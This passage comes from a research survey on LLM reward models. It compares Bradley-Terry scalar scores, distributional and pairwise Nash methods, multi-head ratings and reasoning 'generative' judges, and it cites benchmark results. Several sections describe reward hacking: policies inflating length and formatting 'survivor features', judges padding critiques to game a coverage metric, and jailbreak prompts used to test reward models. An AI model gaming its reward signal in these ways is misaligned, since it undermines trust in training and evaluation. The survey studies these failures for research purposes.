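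There are few direct measurements of intransitivity in human preferences. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) notes that there is no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) proposes a reward model that can represent circular preferences, but tests it on artificial ones. The researchers took answers with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and switched the criterion from one comparison to the next to create four test sets of 216 to 363 cases each.

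Xing's analysis of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between answers from two language models, comes closest. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, Xing had 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The log-odds of one model beating another divide into a part that a single score per model can reproduce and a cyclic part that it can't. The cyclic part made up 4.2% of the total, measured in squared log-odds. Some of that is noise from the limited number of votes. In 2,000 simulations of votes from the best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores, the cyclic part averaged 2.5% and reached 4.2% in fewer than 1% of them.

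The excess is therefore probably real but very small. After a rough correction for noise, using the best scores in place of the true vote shares loses about 0.0013 bits of information per comparison. In the two-to-one circle the loss is 0.082 bits, about sixty times as much. When Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, the excess was no longer significant at the 5% level (p = 0.06). Some of the excess might also disappear with a curve other than the logistic. The votes compare whole models across many prompts, whereas a reward model compares answers to one prompt, and circles may be more or less common there.

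There is more evidence on language models acting as judges. On long answers to questions, *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) reports circles (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) in 4.7% of cases for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. For comparison, a judge who tossed a coin for each pair would produce a circle in 25% of cases. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) shows that even a judge who follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly produces some circles, almost all of them among closely matched items. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026), four model judges compared summaries of the same documents. The median document had no circles, and most circles came from a small share of documents, typically ones whose summaries differed only slightly in quality.

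*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (Chawla, Thompson and Young, 2026) tests whether a single score can explain preferences, allowing for chance and without relying on the logistic curve. If a judge compares options by their fixed scores plus independent random noise, and usually picks A over B and B over C, then it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of those choices. Seven language models broke this rule more than chance would explain in nearly every task, even with the wording and order of the options held fixed.

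Two of those tasks asked which of two cities has more people and which of two isotopes has the longer half-life. The correct answers follow a single order, so the violations must be errors by the judge. A reward model flexible enough to represent the violations would reproduce those errors. For human choices about whom a runaway car should kill, Chawla's team fitted a mixture of internally consistent orderings, and the fit used the equivalent of about 2.6 orderings. This suggests that there are groups of people who disagree, which can make a single score misleading even when the choices contain no circle.

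### Averaging over people who disagree

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is, which criterion they applied, or a passing mistake. They proved that a Bradley-Terry model fit to such data ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the share of raters who prefer an answer to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives.

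The proof follows from the training loss. At its minimum, the slope with respect to each score is zero. With unlimited data and every pair compared equally often, this means that for each answer a

Σ σ(r(a) − r(b)) = Σ P(a preferred to b)

where both sums run over the other answers b. The fit therefore matches each answer's average win rate, though it may get individual pairs wrong. A higher score always means a higher average win rate, so the two rankings agree. In the example above, A wins 60% of its comparisons on average and B wins 64%, which is why B comes out on top.

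The Borda count is also an average of percentiles. Each rater contributes the answer's position in their own ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, regardless of how strongly they feel about it.

Suppose giving answer A instead of answer B benefits 60% of users by 1 unit and harms 40% by 10 units. The average effect is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 10, or −3.4 units. Yet 60% of users choose A, so the Bradley-Terry model gives A a higher reward than B, by log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. The comparisons would be the same if the minority lost 1,000 units or a hundredth of a unit. Siththaranjan et al. give the example of a college-admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from wealthy families. Most users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college, so training makes the chatbot mention the grants less. This benefits most users slightly but does much more harm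 to the students who need the grants.

Siththaranjan's team also proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons, however many it has. This weakens the example as an argument against the single number, because the problem comes from asking people only which answer they prefer. The average of −3.4 is itself a single number, and a model trained on accurate ratings of benefit would learn it. A model that compared answers in pairs would predict the 60% correctly but still have no information about the 10 units. However, Christiano's team found that ratings are less consistent than comparisons, and Siththaranjan's team warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

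Bradley-Terry scores can still rank answers by average benefit when raters disagree. Under a mild condition, they do so if raters' departures from the average follow the same distribution for every answer. The ranking can be distorted when some answers divide raters more than others do.

### Compressing many qualities into one score

The critics also argue that a single number makes reward hacking easier. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) calls its version of this argument the Proxy Compression Hypothesis. People's preferences depend on many features of an answer, such as truthfulness, tone and safety. The reward model compresses these features into one score, so very different answers can get the same score, as a valid proof and a fabricated argument might.

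Training then favours whichever high-scoring answers are easiest to produce. Wang and colleagues call traits such as length and deferential formatting "survivor features", meaning that they still affect the score when subtler qualities no longer do. It is easier for a policy to add these traits than to reason better. Wang and colleagues also say that when developers update the reward model and the policy in turn, the two can converge on the same blind spots.

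This framework organises other people's findings and doesn't single out the scalar head. Wang's team apply it equally to automatic checks that pass or fail an answer, and they attribute the compression partly to limited model capacity and short context windows. They also represent the true objective as a function that outputs a single number.

Suppose each answer has ratings out of ten for correctness and polish, and the true objective is a weighted average that gives correctness three times the weight of polish. An answer with 9 for correctness and 3 for polish is worth 7.5, and one with 3 and 9 is worth 4.5. A reward model that weights the ratings equally gives both answers 6, and a policy trained on it gains reward by replacing correctness with polish whenever polish is easier to achieve. Both rules produce a single number, and the harm comes from the wrong weights. The case for a more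 detailed output therefore depends on whether it makes the right weights easier to learn.

### Learning a range of scores

Siththaranjan's team proposed that the reward model output a probability distribution over scores, whose width reflects disagreement in the data. One version outputs the mean and variance of a normal distribution, and the other outputs a probability for each of several fixed score levels. Both train on ordinary comparisons, by maximising the probability that a score drawn at random for the chosen answer exceeds one drawn for the rejected answer. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) extends the idea and shows that the Bradley-Terry model is a special case.

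The normal version can't represent a majority circle, because the answer with the higher mean always wins more than half the time. The version with fixed levels can represent one, just as three-sided dice numbered 2-4-9, 1-6-8 and 3-5-7 form a circle in which each die beats the next five times in nine.

Siththaranjan's team tested both versions on a dataset from Anthropic. Raters had chosen the more helpful answer in half the comparisons and the less harmful answer in the other half, but the reward model's input didn't indicate which criterion applied. The researchers then used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one.

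A standard reward model trained only on the helpfulness half did so 52.4% of the time. One trained only on the harmlessness half did so 3.7% of the time, but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Training on both gave 25.1%. Predicting distributions didn't help when answers were ranked by their mean scores, which gave 30.5% and 32.1%. The improvement came from ranking answers pessimistically, by the 1st percentile of their score distributions. With fixed levels, this cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model trained on both halves.

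The method therefore detected a disagreement that nobody had labelled, and the researchers could use it to penalise answers that were helpful by one standard and harmful by another. But the pessimistic score is also a single number, so the benefit came from learning more about each answer before computing that score.

### Comparing answers in pairs

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) replaces the score for each answer with a preference model that takes two answers as input and predicts the probability that a person prefers one to the other. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each by two to one, the model can learn a probability of two-thirds for each of these preferences.

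The policy then needs a new goal, because every answer in the circle loses to another. Munos and colleagues look for a policy that wins at least half its comparisons against any rival:

π* = argmax over π of min over π′ of P(π preferred to π′)

This is a Nash equilibrium, a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In the circle, the strategy gives each answer a third of the time. Against a rival that always answers A, it ties when it answers A, wins a third of the time when it answers B and wins two-thirds of the time when it answers C. Counting a tie as half a win, its average win rate is one half. A policy that always answered A would lose two-thirds of the time to one that always answered C.

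Munos's team argue that the Nash policy suits a divided population better. In their example, three groups of raters of almost equal size favour different answers, and the answers' scores are almost equal too. A policy that simply maximises the score always gives the top-scoring answer, while the Nash policy gives each answer about a third of the time. The contrast is smaller with a KL penalty, because a penalised policy stays close to the starting policy when scores are almost equal. If the starting policy mixed the three answers, the penalised policy may too.

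The preference model also has a theoretical advantage on unfamiliar material. Bradley-Terry scores depend on which answers raters happened to compare, as the example with B and C showed. With unlimited data, a preference model's estimate of how likely people are to prefer one answer to another would not depend on which pairs were compared. Developers have limited data, however, and Munos and colleagues accept that a preference model will then still be less accurate on pairs unlike those it has seen.

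In training, the policy plays against a blend of itself and its starting version, and its reward is the predicted probability of winning. On the Reddit summaries, a large language model, PaLM 2, picked the best of these policies over one trained with ordinary RLHF 60% of the time. For the worst of the eight blend settings, the figure was 15%. Munos's team say the experiment doesn't show that either method is better, because the two relied on different learned models and the team hadn't tuned the settings.

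Pairwise models need more computation. Comparing 16 answers with one another takes 120 readings, while scoring them takes 16. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* reduces the computation by giving each answer a short list of numbers and calculating preferences from the lists. With two numbers each, the preference for a over b can depend on a₁b₂ − a₂b₁, which changes sign when the answers swap places. If the two numbers are treated as coordinates, three answers spaced evenly on a circle around the origin form a cycle in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the computation grows only in proportion to the number of answers. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) also keeps the pairwise data, but replaces the game with a chain of answers in which each new one tends to be preferred to the one before.

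### Scoring several qualities

Developers can also collect a separate rating for each quality. Rubrics, which are written lists of criteria, extend this idea. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, attached two heads to one language model. They trained one to give a single score, using comparisons and the Bradley-Terry loss, and the other to predict ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, using squared error. Both heads read the same hidden state, so training the second pushes the network to keep information about these qualities that the first can also use.

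Zhang's team trained 2-billion-parameter reward models on comparisons from the Unified-Feedback dataset, using human ratings from HelpSteer2 for the second head. They tested accuracy on new comparisons from Unified-Feedback and on two outside benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which each model scored the preferred answer higher, after training on either 400,000 or 40,000 comparisons.

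| Reward model | Unified-Feedback (familiar) | HHH Alignment (outside) | MT-Bench (outside) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary single score | 72.1 / 68.8 | 73.4 / 70.3 | 71.2 / 69.1 |
| Ensemble of three | 72.8 / 69.9 | 76.8 / 72.2 | 73.7 / 71.1 |
| GRM, which also trains on generating text | 73.8 / 71.3 | 79.6 / 75.1 | 73.4 / 72.8 |
| Two heads, using only the ordinary score | 76.0 / 72.9 | 83.2 / 77.4 | 73.4 / 73.0 |

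With the larger dataset, the two-headed model beat the ordinary one by 9.8 points on HHH Alignment, a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. That was more than twice its gain on familiar material. On MT-Bench its gain was 2.2 points, and the ensemble did slightly better. Zhang's team also used PPO to train policies against each model, and GPT-4o preferred the policies trained on the two-headed model 71% to 76% of the time.

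The version in the table does not use the second head after training, so the reward model that generalised best still gave each answer one number. In the policy experiments, averaging the two heads worked about as well as using the ordinary score alone. A 2-billion-parameter model trained only on separate ratings, without the comparisons, averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs with a known better answer. That is about chance, and the ordinary model averaged 68.2%, although the two had different training data.

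The two-headed model was also trained on ratings that the ordinary model lacked, so the experiment shows the value of more informative training data at least as much as it shows a flaw in using a single number.

When Zhang and colleagues optimised a policy against the ordinary model, using prompts from outside its training data, ratings for complexity and verbosity rose while those for helpfulness, correctness and coherence fell. With the two-headed model, all five ratings rose. We would expect these results if the compression argument were right, but the ratings came from the two-headed model's own second head, so they aren't independent.

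### Whether the right order is enough

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model only needs to put answers in the right order, a property they call order consistency, and doesn't need to predict choice probabilities. If the true rewards of three answers are 0, 1 and 2, a model that scores them 0, 1 and 10 will still select the same answer in best-of-n sampling. They suggest that an ordinary classifier, trained to tell chosen answers from rejected ones, can provide order consistency without the Bradley-Terry structure.

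The argument works for best-of-n but not for the KL-penalised training in RLHF, where the size of the gaps between scores matters. If the starting policy is equally likely to give each of the three answers and the KL coefficient is 1, the optimal policy gives the highest-scoring answer 67% of the time when the scores are 0, 1 and 2, and more than 99.9% of the time when they are 0, 1 and 10. Munos and colleagues show that maximising the average score can conflict with winning comparisons even when the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose one policy always gives an answer that scores 1, and another gives an answer that scores 10 30% of the time and 0 otherwise. The second has the higher average score, 3 against 1, but people would prefer the first policy's answer 51% of the time.

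Sun and colleagues also assume that every answer has a fixed true value, which raters perceive with some bias. But in Condorcet's paradox there is no true order to preserve. They therefore answer the complaint that the Bradley-Terry formula is unrealistic, but not the one that a divided population has no single ranking.

A more practical reply is that reinforcement learning has to weigh qualities against one another eventually. A policy update must make some answers more likely and others less likely, so an answer that is more helpful but less safe has to be judged overall. The distributional method does this with a pessimistic score, and a model that gives several ratings needs weights to combine them. Nash learning uses the predicted probability that an answer beats the current opponent, which is also one number per answer, though it changes with the opponent. These methods still reduce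 preferences to a single number, but they do it later, which lets developers choose how.

A single score can fit raters' preferences perfectly even when those preferences are the wrong ones to learn. Suppose answer A has a true value of 2 and answer B has a true value of 1, but B's familiar format makes raters value it 2 points higher. If every answer's format adds a fixed bonus like this, the log-odds of raters' choices add up to zero around every loop of comparisons, and the Bradley-Terry model fits them exactly, with B ahead by 3 to 2. A pairwise model would learn the same preference for B. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate an answer's true value from raters' default tastes and how attentive they were.

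Recording more than the choice, such as how long it took, might help. Xing reanalysed an experiment in which 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore gave some information about the size of the difference, which a single choice gives very little of. However, the task was perceptual and did not require anyone to notice a subtle error in a fluent answer.

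## Second view: the model scores answers without reasoning about them

Finding a subtle error in a fluent answer usually takes several steps of reasoning, but a scalar reward model produces a score without writing out any steps. Some researchers see this, more than the single-number output, as the main weakness of such models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) classes the scalar reward model as a pure "System 1" component, using psychologists' term for fast, automatic judgement. The proposed remedy is a reward model that writes out its reasoning before it judges.

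### The argument

A language model passes every token through a fixed stack of layers, each building on the one below. A longer answer adds tokens that are processed in parallel, but the number of layers still limits how many sequential steps can come before the score. A model that writes text can get around this limit because it uses the text it has already written to compute each new token. It can work through a sum line by line, using each result in the next line. A scalar head produces its score in one pass, however long or difficult the answer is.

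The labels add to the problem because they record which answer won but not why, so relying on any feature that tends to accompany winning answers will reduce the training loss. Length and a confident tone are much easier to detect in one forward pass than an algebra mistake.

In *RM-R1*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) examined a public set of about 80,000 comparisons and found that in roughly 30% of the data, mostly maths and code, every rejected answer contained a formatting marker that no accepted answer had. A reward model could get all of those pairs right by detecting the marker, without checking any maths or code.

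### A fluent mistake

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from a set of school maths problems. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and pays $10 a month for Netflix. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, but he gets 20% off for taking both. The pair costs $16, so he pays $26 and saves $34. A language model's clear, orderly solution missed the word "each", priced the pair at $8, and gave a saving of $42. A discriminative verifier, which outputs a correctness score in a single pass, gave this solution 0.999 out of 1, while a verifier that first wrote out a check gave it 0.0015.

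If the correct solution won every training comparison and was also the longer one in 90% of them, a reward model that has learned only about length can score the longer solution log 9, or about 2.2, higher and predict 90% of the labels correctly. This cuts its average loss from 0.69, the loss from guessing, to 0.33. But the model also prefers the wrong $42 solution, with 90% confidence, to a shorter correct one such as "10 + 0.8 × 20 = 26, and 60 − 26 = 34."

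The shortcut also slows further learning. The gradient from each comparison is scaled by one minus the probability the model gave to the winner, which starts at 0.5. Once the model has learned about length, this factor averages 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, almost two-thirds lower.

The rest of the training pressure remains, so a network that could spot the error in one pass would eventually learn to do so. A dataset in which length did not predict the winner would also remove the shortcut, without any reasoning. The problem in this example is therefore partly the data. But the discriminative verifier that gave a score of 0.999 was trained on solutions marked correct or incorrect, so a human preference for long answers can't explain its mistake.

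### Writing the judgement

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues keep the language model's ordinary output layer. They show the model a problem x and a solution y, ask whether the answer is correct, and use the probability that the next token is "Yes" as the reward:

r(x, y) = P(Yes | x, y)

Training is ordinary next-token prediction, with "Yes" as the target after correct solutions and "No" after incorrect ones. This is a generative reward model, but it does no written reasoning, because the verdict is the first thing it writes. In the reasoning version, the model writes a critique v before the verdict:

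r(x, y) = P(Yes | x, y, v)

The verdict can now depend on intermediate results in the critique, such as the $16 price.

Training this version requires example critiques. The team first considered asking a language model to check solutions and keeping the critiques that reached the right verdict. Many of these critiques were poor, because even a guessed verdict is right half the time. They improved when the model could also see a correct reference solution, which the trained verifier does not see.

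When a 9-billion-parameter reasoning verifier chose among solutions from Gemini 1.0 Pro, the share of school maths problems solved rose from 73% to 93.4%. The reasoning verifier also did better than a discriminative verifier choosing among the same solutions.

In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to preferences, using a model that reads two answers and names the better one. They first trained it on samples of its own reasoning that picked the answer labelled as better, which left accuracy on familiar comparisons almost unchanged at 67.4%. They then used DPO to favour reasoning that led to the right verdict over reasoning that led to the wrong one, and accuracy rose to 73.9%.

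In this matched test, a Bradley-Terry model trained from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and on the same 61,000 comparisons as the reasoning model scored about 73–74%, as did a generative model that gave its verdict without reasoning. The reasoning model matched them only by taking a majority vote over 32 judgements, so on familiar material it used much more computation for no gain. Mahan's team found that it did better than the others on unfamiliar material.

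### Choosing the criteria

A maths solution is right or wrong, but a general-purpose reward model also needs criteria for what matters in each answer. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, trained DeepSeek-GRM to write principles for each prompt, critique the answers against them, and then score each answer from 1 to 10.

The DeepSeek-GRM paper first tested whether principles help at all. On a set of hard chat comparisons, the untrained Gemma-2-27B chose the better answer 59.1% of the time without principles, 64.0% with principles it wrote itself, and 68.0% with filtered principles from GPT-4o. The filter used the correct labels for the same test pairs to discard principles that led GPT-4o to the wrong verdict, so the 68.0% shows what well-chosen principles could add, not what a model can achieve alone. In the finished DeepSeek-GRM, leaving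 out the principles lowered average accuracy from 69.9% to 67.5%.

RM-R1 first classifies each prompt as reasoning or chat. For reasoning prompts, which include maths, code and questions that need expert knowledge, it solves the problem itself and compares both candidate answers with its solution. For chat prompts, it writes a weighted rubric and evaluates the answers against it.

When comparing two answers about the symptoms of sickle-cell disease, RM-R1 weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It identified atypical symptoms in the longer list and chose the other answer. A version trained without example critiques from stronger models credited the longer list for its wide range.

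### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Much of these models' training is reinforcement learning, with the judge as the policy. The judge writes several judgements of the same pair, and each earns a reward if its verdict matches the label. RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM give +1 for a match and −1 otherwise.

The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO that compares each judgement with the others in its group. It subtracts the group's average reward from each judgement's reward and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. RM-R1 writes seven judgements for each pair, and each earns +1 if right and −1 if wrong. If five are right, the average is 0.43 and the standard deviation is 0.90, so each right judgement gets +0.63 and each wrong one gets −1.58. GRPO then raises the probability of every token in the right judgements and lowers it in the wrong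 ones. If all seven agree, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from that pair.

Before this stage, Chen, Li and colleagues trained RM-R1 to imitate about 8,700 judgements written by stronger models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The DeepSeek-GRM team first trained its model on judgements sampled from pretrained models, after removing wrong judgements and pairs that were too easy.

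Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) used no human labels in *J1*. They constructed 22,000 pairs of answers in which they already knew which answer was better. For maths problems, the worse answer was an incorrect one. For chat prompts, a language model altered the instruction and answered the altered version, so the worse answer was plausible but answered the wrong question.

Judges that compare two answers often change their verdict when the answers swap places. The 8-billion-parameter J1 did so on 36.8% of pairs from a benchmark of checkable problems, even though it had trained on both orders. Whitehouse's team also trained a pointwise version, which sees one answer at a time and scores it from 0 to 10. They still trained it on pairs, rewarding it when it gave the better answer the higher score. Order can't affect this judge's scores, but it gave both answers the same score in 9.4% of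 pairs. It ranked 53.8% of pairs correctly, while the pairwise judge was right in both orders on 39.1%.

### Averaging and voting

A scalar model gives an answer the same score every time. A generative judge can write a different critique each time, so developers can improve its accuracy by using more computation. Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues average the probability of "Yes" over 32 critiques. For one wrong solution to a competition problem, the average was 0.438. If each critique ended in a near-certain verdict, about 14 of the 32 missed the error and approved the solution, while the rest rejected it.

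DeepSeek-GRM adds up the scores from its samples. With 32 samples, an answer's total can range from 32 to 320, so ties are rarer than on a ten-point scale. Liu and colleagues also trained a scalar reward model, the meta reward model, to predict whether a critique had reached the right verdict, and counted only the half of the samples that it rated highest.

Voting removes only errors that vary from sample to sample. If each judgement had an independent 70% chance of being right, a majority vote of 31 judgements would be right about 99% of the time. The 70-billion-parameter J1 was right 69.6% of the time with one judgement and 70.4% with 32. Most of its errors must therefore recur across samples, and a policy could learn to exploit them.

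### Comparisons with scalar models

Of the three 2025 models, DeepSeek-GRM has the most closely matched comparison with a scalar head. Liu and colleagues trained a scalar Bradley-Terry model from the same base as DeepSeek-GRM, Gemma-2-27B, with all the training data it could use. They also trained a hybrid, CLoud, which writes a critique and then scores the answer with a scalar head. The table gives accuracy in percent on four benchmarks. PPE Preference contains human votes from Chatbot Arena, PPE Correctness contains problems with checkable answers, and RMB covers helpfulness and harmlessness.

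| Model | RewardBench | PPE Preference | PPE Correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar Bradley-Terry model | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| CLoud (critique, then scalar head) | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, one judgement | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| DeepSeek-GRM, 32 judgements and meta reward model | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

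DeepSeek-GRM has the higher average, but its results fit poorly with the argument that scalar models do worse because they don't reason. A written check should help most on checkable problems, yet the scalar model led by 6.9 points on PPE Correctness, and still led by 3.5 after DeepSeek-GRM used 32 judgements and filtering. The scalar model also led on human preferences. A written check may help only when the judge can carry it out correctly, and Gemma-2-27B may not have been good enough at maths and code. Long reasoning was not sufficient either. On a sample of 300 RewardBench comparisons, DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model trained for long reasoning, did worse than a 236-billion-parameter judge that had completed only the first stage of DeepSeek-GRM's training.

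RM-R1's best 32-billion-parameter version chose the right answer on 91.8% of the maths items in RM-Bench, a benchmark designed to detect judges that reward style over substance. The best public scalar model in the comparison, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, scored 65.6%. Averaged over three benchmarks, RM-R1 led by 81.5% to 78.8%, though the scalar model led on RewardBench by 95.1% to 90.9%. The two models had different base models and training data.

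Chen, Li and colleagues also tested whether reasoning helps by training two judges from the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on the same comparisons. The judge that gave only a verdict averaged 77.4%, and the one that reasoned first averaged 81.2%. Only the reasoning judge learned from critiques by stronger models, so part of the gain may come from those models' knowledge. The result supports written reasoning, but neither judge had a scalar head, so it doesn't show that a scalar head would have done worse than an answer-only judge.

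J1's largest version scored 69.6% on PPE overall, against 67.5% for the scalar model that Liu's team trained. The two models were not matched, since J1 started from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and trained on 22,000 synthetic pairs, while the scalar model started from Gemma-2-27B and trained on 237,000 pairs. J1 led only on the checkable problems (72.9% against 66.7%), and the scalar model led on human preferences (68.3% against 66.3%). Whitehouse and colleagues matched the base model and data only in their comparison with EvalPlanner, another reasoning judge, which was trained with DPO. J1 beat EvalPlanner by 1.7 points at 70 billion parameters and by 5.7 at 8 billion, which is evidence for J1's training method.

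Training method mattered even more in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), which compared Qwen3 judges of creative writing at five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, the judges that reasoned predicted the labels better than those that gave only a verdict. But a 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned without further training was right only 60.0% of the time. Training it to imitate a larger model's reasoning raised this to 64.7%, and GRPO raised it to 83.2%. The answer-only judges were trained by supervised fine-tuning, so the comparison does not separate the effect of reasoning from that of reinforcement learning. When Raychev's team trained policies on these judges, the judges' ranking often reversed.

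Two other teams reported strong results in 2026, both without matched scalar models. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, tested judges on seven recent benchmarks. Their 32-billion-parameter reasoning judge averaged 73.0%, just ahead of INF-ORM at 71.8%. GPT-5, which they prompted to act as a judge with no special training, scored 74.6%. Among smaller models the order was different, with 68.7% for an 8-billion-parameter scalar model and 63.4% for their 7-billion-parameter judge. (The paper gives 64.8% for the latter, but its seven scores average 63.4%.)

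Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) introduced STEP-GRM, an 8-billion-parameter judge, in *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough*. It averaged 81.5% across RewardBench and RM-Bench, compared with 80.6% for the best scalar model in their comparison, which has 27 billion parameters. The scalar model scored higher on RewardBench (93.8% against 87.2%) but lower on RM-Bench (67.3% against 75.7%).

Reasoning therefore seems to help most when the judge is large and the task is maths or code. It does not give a general advantage over a scalar model with good training data.

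### Right verdicts from bad reasoning

Reinforcement learning on verdicts has its own weakness, because a judge choosing between two answers can guess and be right half the time. A correct verdict is therefore weaker evidence of sound reasoning than a correct answer to a maths problem, which usually has many possible answers. If a judge works out the better answer in half of all pairs and guesses in the rest, it is right 75% of the time, and a third of its correct verdicts are guesses. GRPO rewards those guesses as much as the sound judgements, and so makes the flawed critiques that came with them more likely.

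Wang, Wang and colleagues measured how often this happens by comparing models' critiques with human ones. The critique was flawed in 26% of right verdicts for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a 7-billion-parameter RM-R1. In one of their illustrations, the judge compares two answers about the causes of the French Revolution. It picks the right answer for its structure and calls both factually correct, while the human critic points out historical errors in the other answer.

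The measure is imperfect because a critique can differ from the human one and still be sound. The team checked its method against 49 hand-labelled judgements, and the version it used for these figures matched 92% of them.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues found that training on verdicts can make the reasoning worse. Their judge lists criteria, decides which answer is better on each, and then gives an overall verdict. Reinforcement learning on the verdict alone raised verdict accuracy from 72.8% to 74.9% but lowered accuracy on the individual criteria from 58.6% to 54.3%. The model had apparently learned to pick a winner and adjust its criteria to match.

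Wang's team responded by using human critiques in training. A judgement gets a reward of 0 if the verdict is wrong and 1 if it is right, plus a bonus if the main points of its critique match the human's with an F1 score above 0.5. The F1 score combines the share of the model's points that the human also made with the share of the human's points that the model also made.

If the human made two points and the judge made four, including both of those, the F1 score is 0.67 and the judge gets the bonus. If the judge made eight points, including both, the score is 0.40 and it gets nothing. The team did not use only the share of human points covered as the measure, because judges tended to hack it, which they could do by listing as many faults as possible.

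Human critiques are expensive, and most preference data don't include them. The team therefore trained another scalar model, MetaRM, to predict the reward from the prompt, both answers and the judge's critique, and used it on the remaining data. MetaRM became less accurate as the judge's writing changed, so they kept updating it during training. Giving the bonus only where human critiques existed worked worse than training on verdicts alone.

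With the same base model and data, adding the critique reward raised the 7-billion-parameter judge's average accuracy from 61.6% to 63.4%, with gains on all seven benchmarks. Its critiques also became more pointed, with words such as "incorrect" and "unusable" appearing more often and "comprehensive" and "clear" less often.

STEP-GRM gets a similar signal without human critiques. A separate model evaluates one criterion at a time, without access to the judge's verdict, and the judge is rewarded for agreeing with it. The judge also learns from reference rubrics during training. Compared with training on verdicts alone, these two additions raised accuracy on individual criteria from 54.3% to 65.8%, but accuracy on the final verdict only from 74.9% to 76.7%. Verdict accuracy would probably have improved more if verdicts depended heavily on the written criteria, so the written reasoning may be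 only part of what determines the verdict.

### Tokens and time

J1's pairwise judgements settled at a length of about 500 tokens during training, and its pointwise judgements at 300 to 400. Chen, Li and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter judge with limits from 512 to 8,192 tokens and found that accuracy improved as the limit rose.

These computing demands multiply in policy training. To score eight answers to a prompt, a scalar model processes each answer once and generates no text. A pointwise judge that uses 350 tokens per judgement generates 2,800 tokens, or about 90,000 if it averages 32 judgements per answer. If the answers are 500 tokens each, 90,000 is more than twenty times what the policy generates. A pairwise judge that compares all 28 pairs in both orders generates 28,000 tokens at 500 per judgement.

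Chen, Li and colleagues argue that developers can avoid most of the delay by letting the policy write its next batch of answers while the judge scores the previous one. If each task takes a minute, a training step takes one minute instead of two. This saves time but not computation, and the policy has to write each batch before it has learned from the previous one.

Critique rewards also make the judge slower to train. In the experiments by Wang, Wang and colleagues, each training step took 196 seconds instead of 156 for the 7-billion-parameter judge, and 766 instead of 655 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Both comparisons assume that scoring overlaps with writing.

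### Back to a single number

The policy usually receives one number per answer, however long the critique is. Zhang's verifier gives an average probability, DeepSeek-GRM gives a sum of scores, and the pointwise J1 gives a single score or an average of several. The critique affects the policy only through that number, so the compression argument still applies.

Pairwise verdicts have to be converted before they can serve as rewards. Mahan and colleagues compare each answer with a fixed reference answer, and the reward is the log-odds that the judge prefers the new one. If 26 of 32 judgements favour the new answer, the reward is log(26/6), or about 1.5. A unanimous vote would make the reward infinite, so developers who count votes have to set a limit. Wang's team ran a double-elimination tournament among the answers and turned the results into scores. *RRC* (2026) also constructs rewards from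 rankings, on the grounds that generative models are better at ranking answers than at scoring them. Raychev's team avoided scores by using an online form of DPO, which needs only the winner and loser of each pair. This method passes on even less of the critique.

Some researchers have put the scalar head back. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), one model generates reasoning about a set of answers, and a copy of it with a scalar head takes that reasoning as input and scores the answers. With two answers, the paper's ranking model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model, so the scorer differs from an ordinary scalar reward model mainly in having reasoning as input.

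## Third view: the training data are at fault, not the single number

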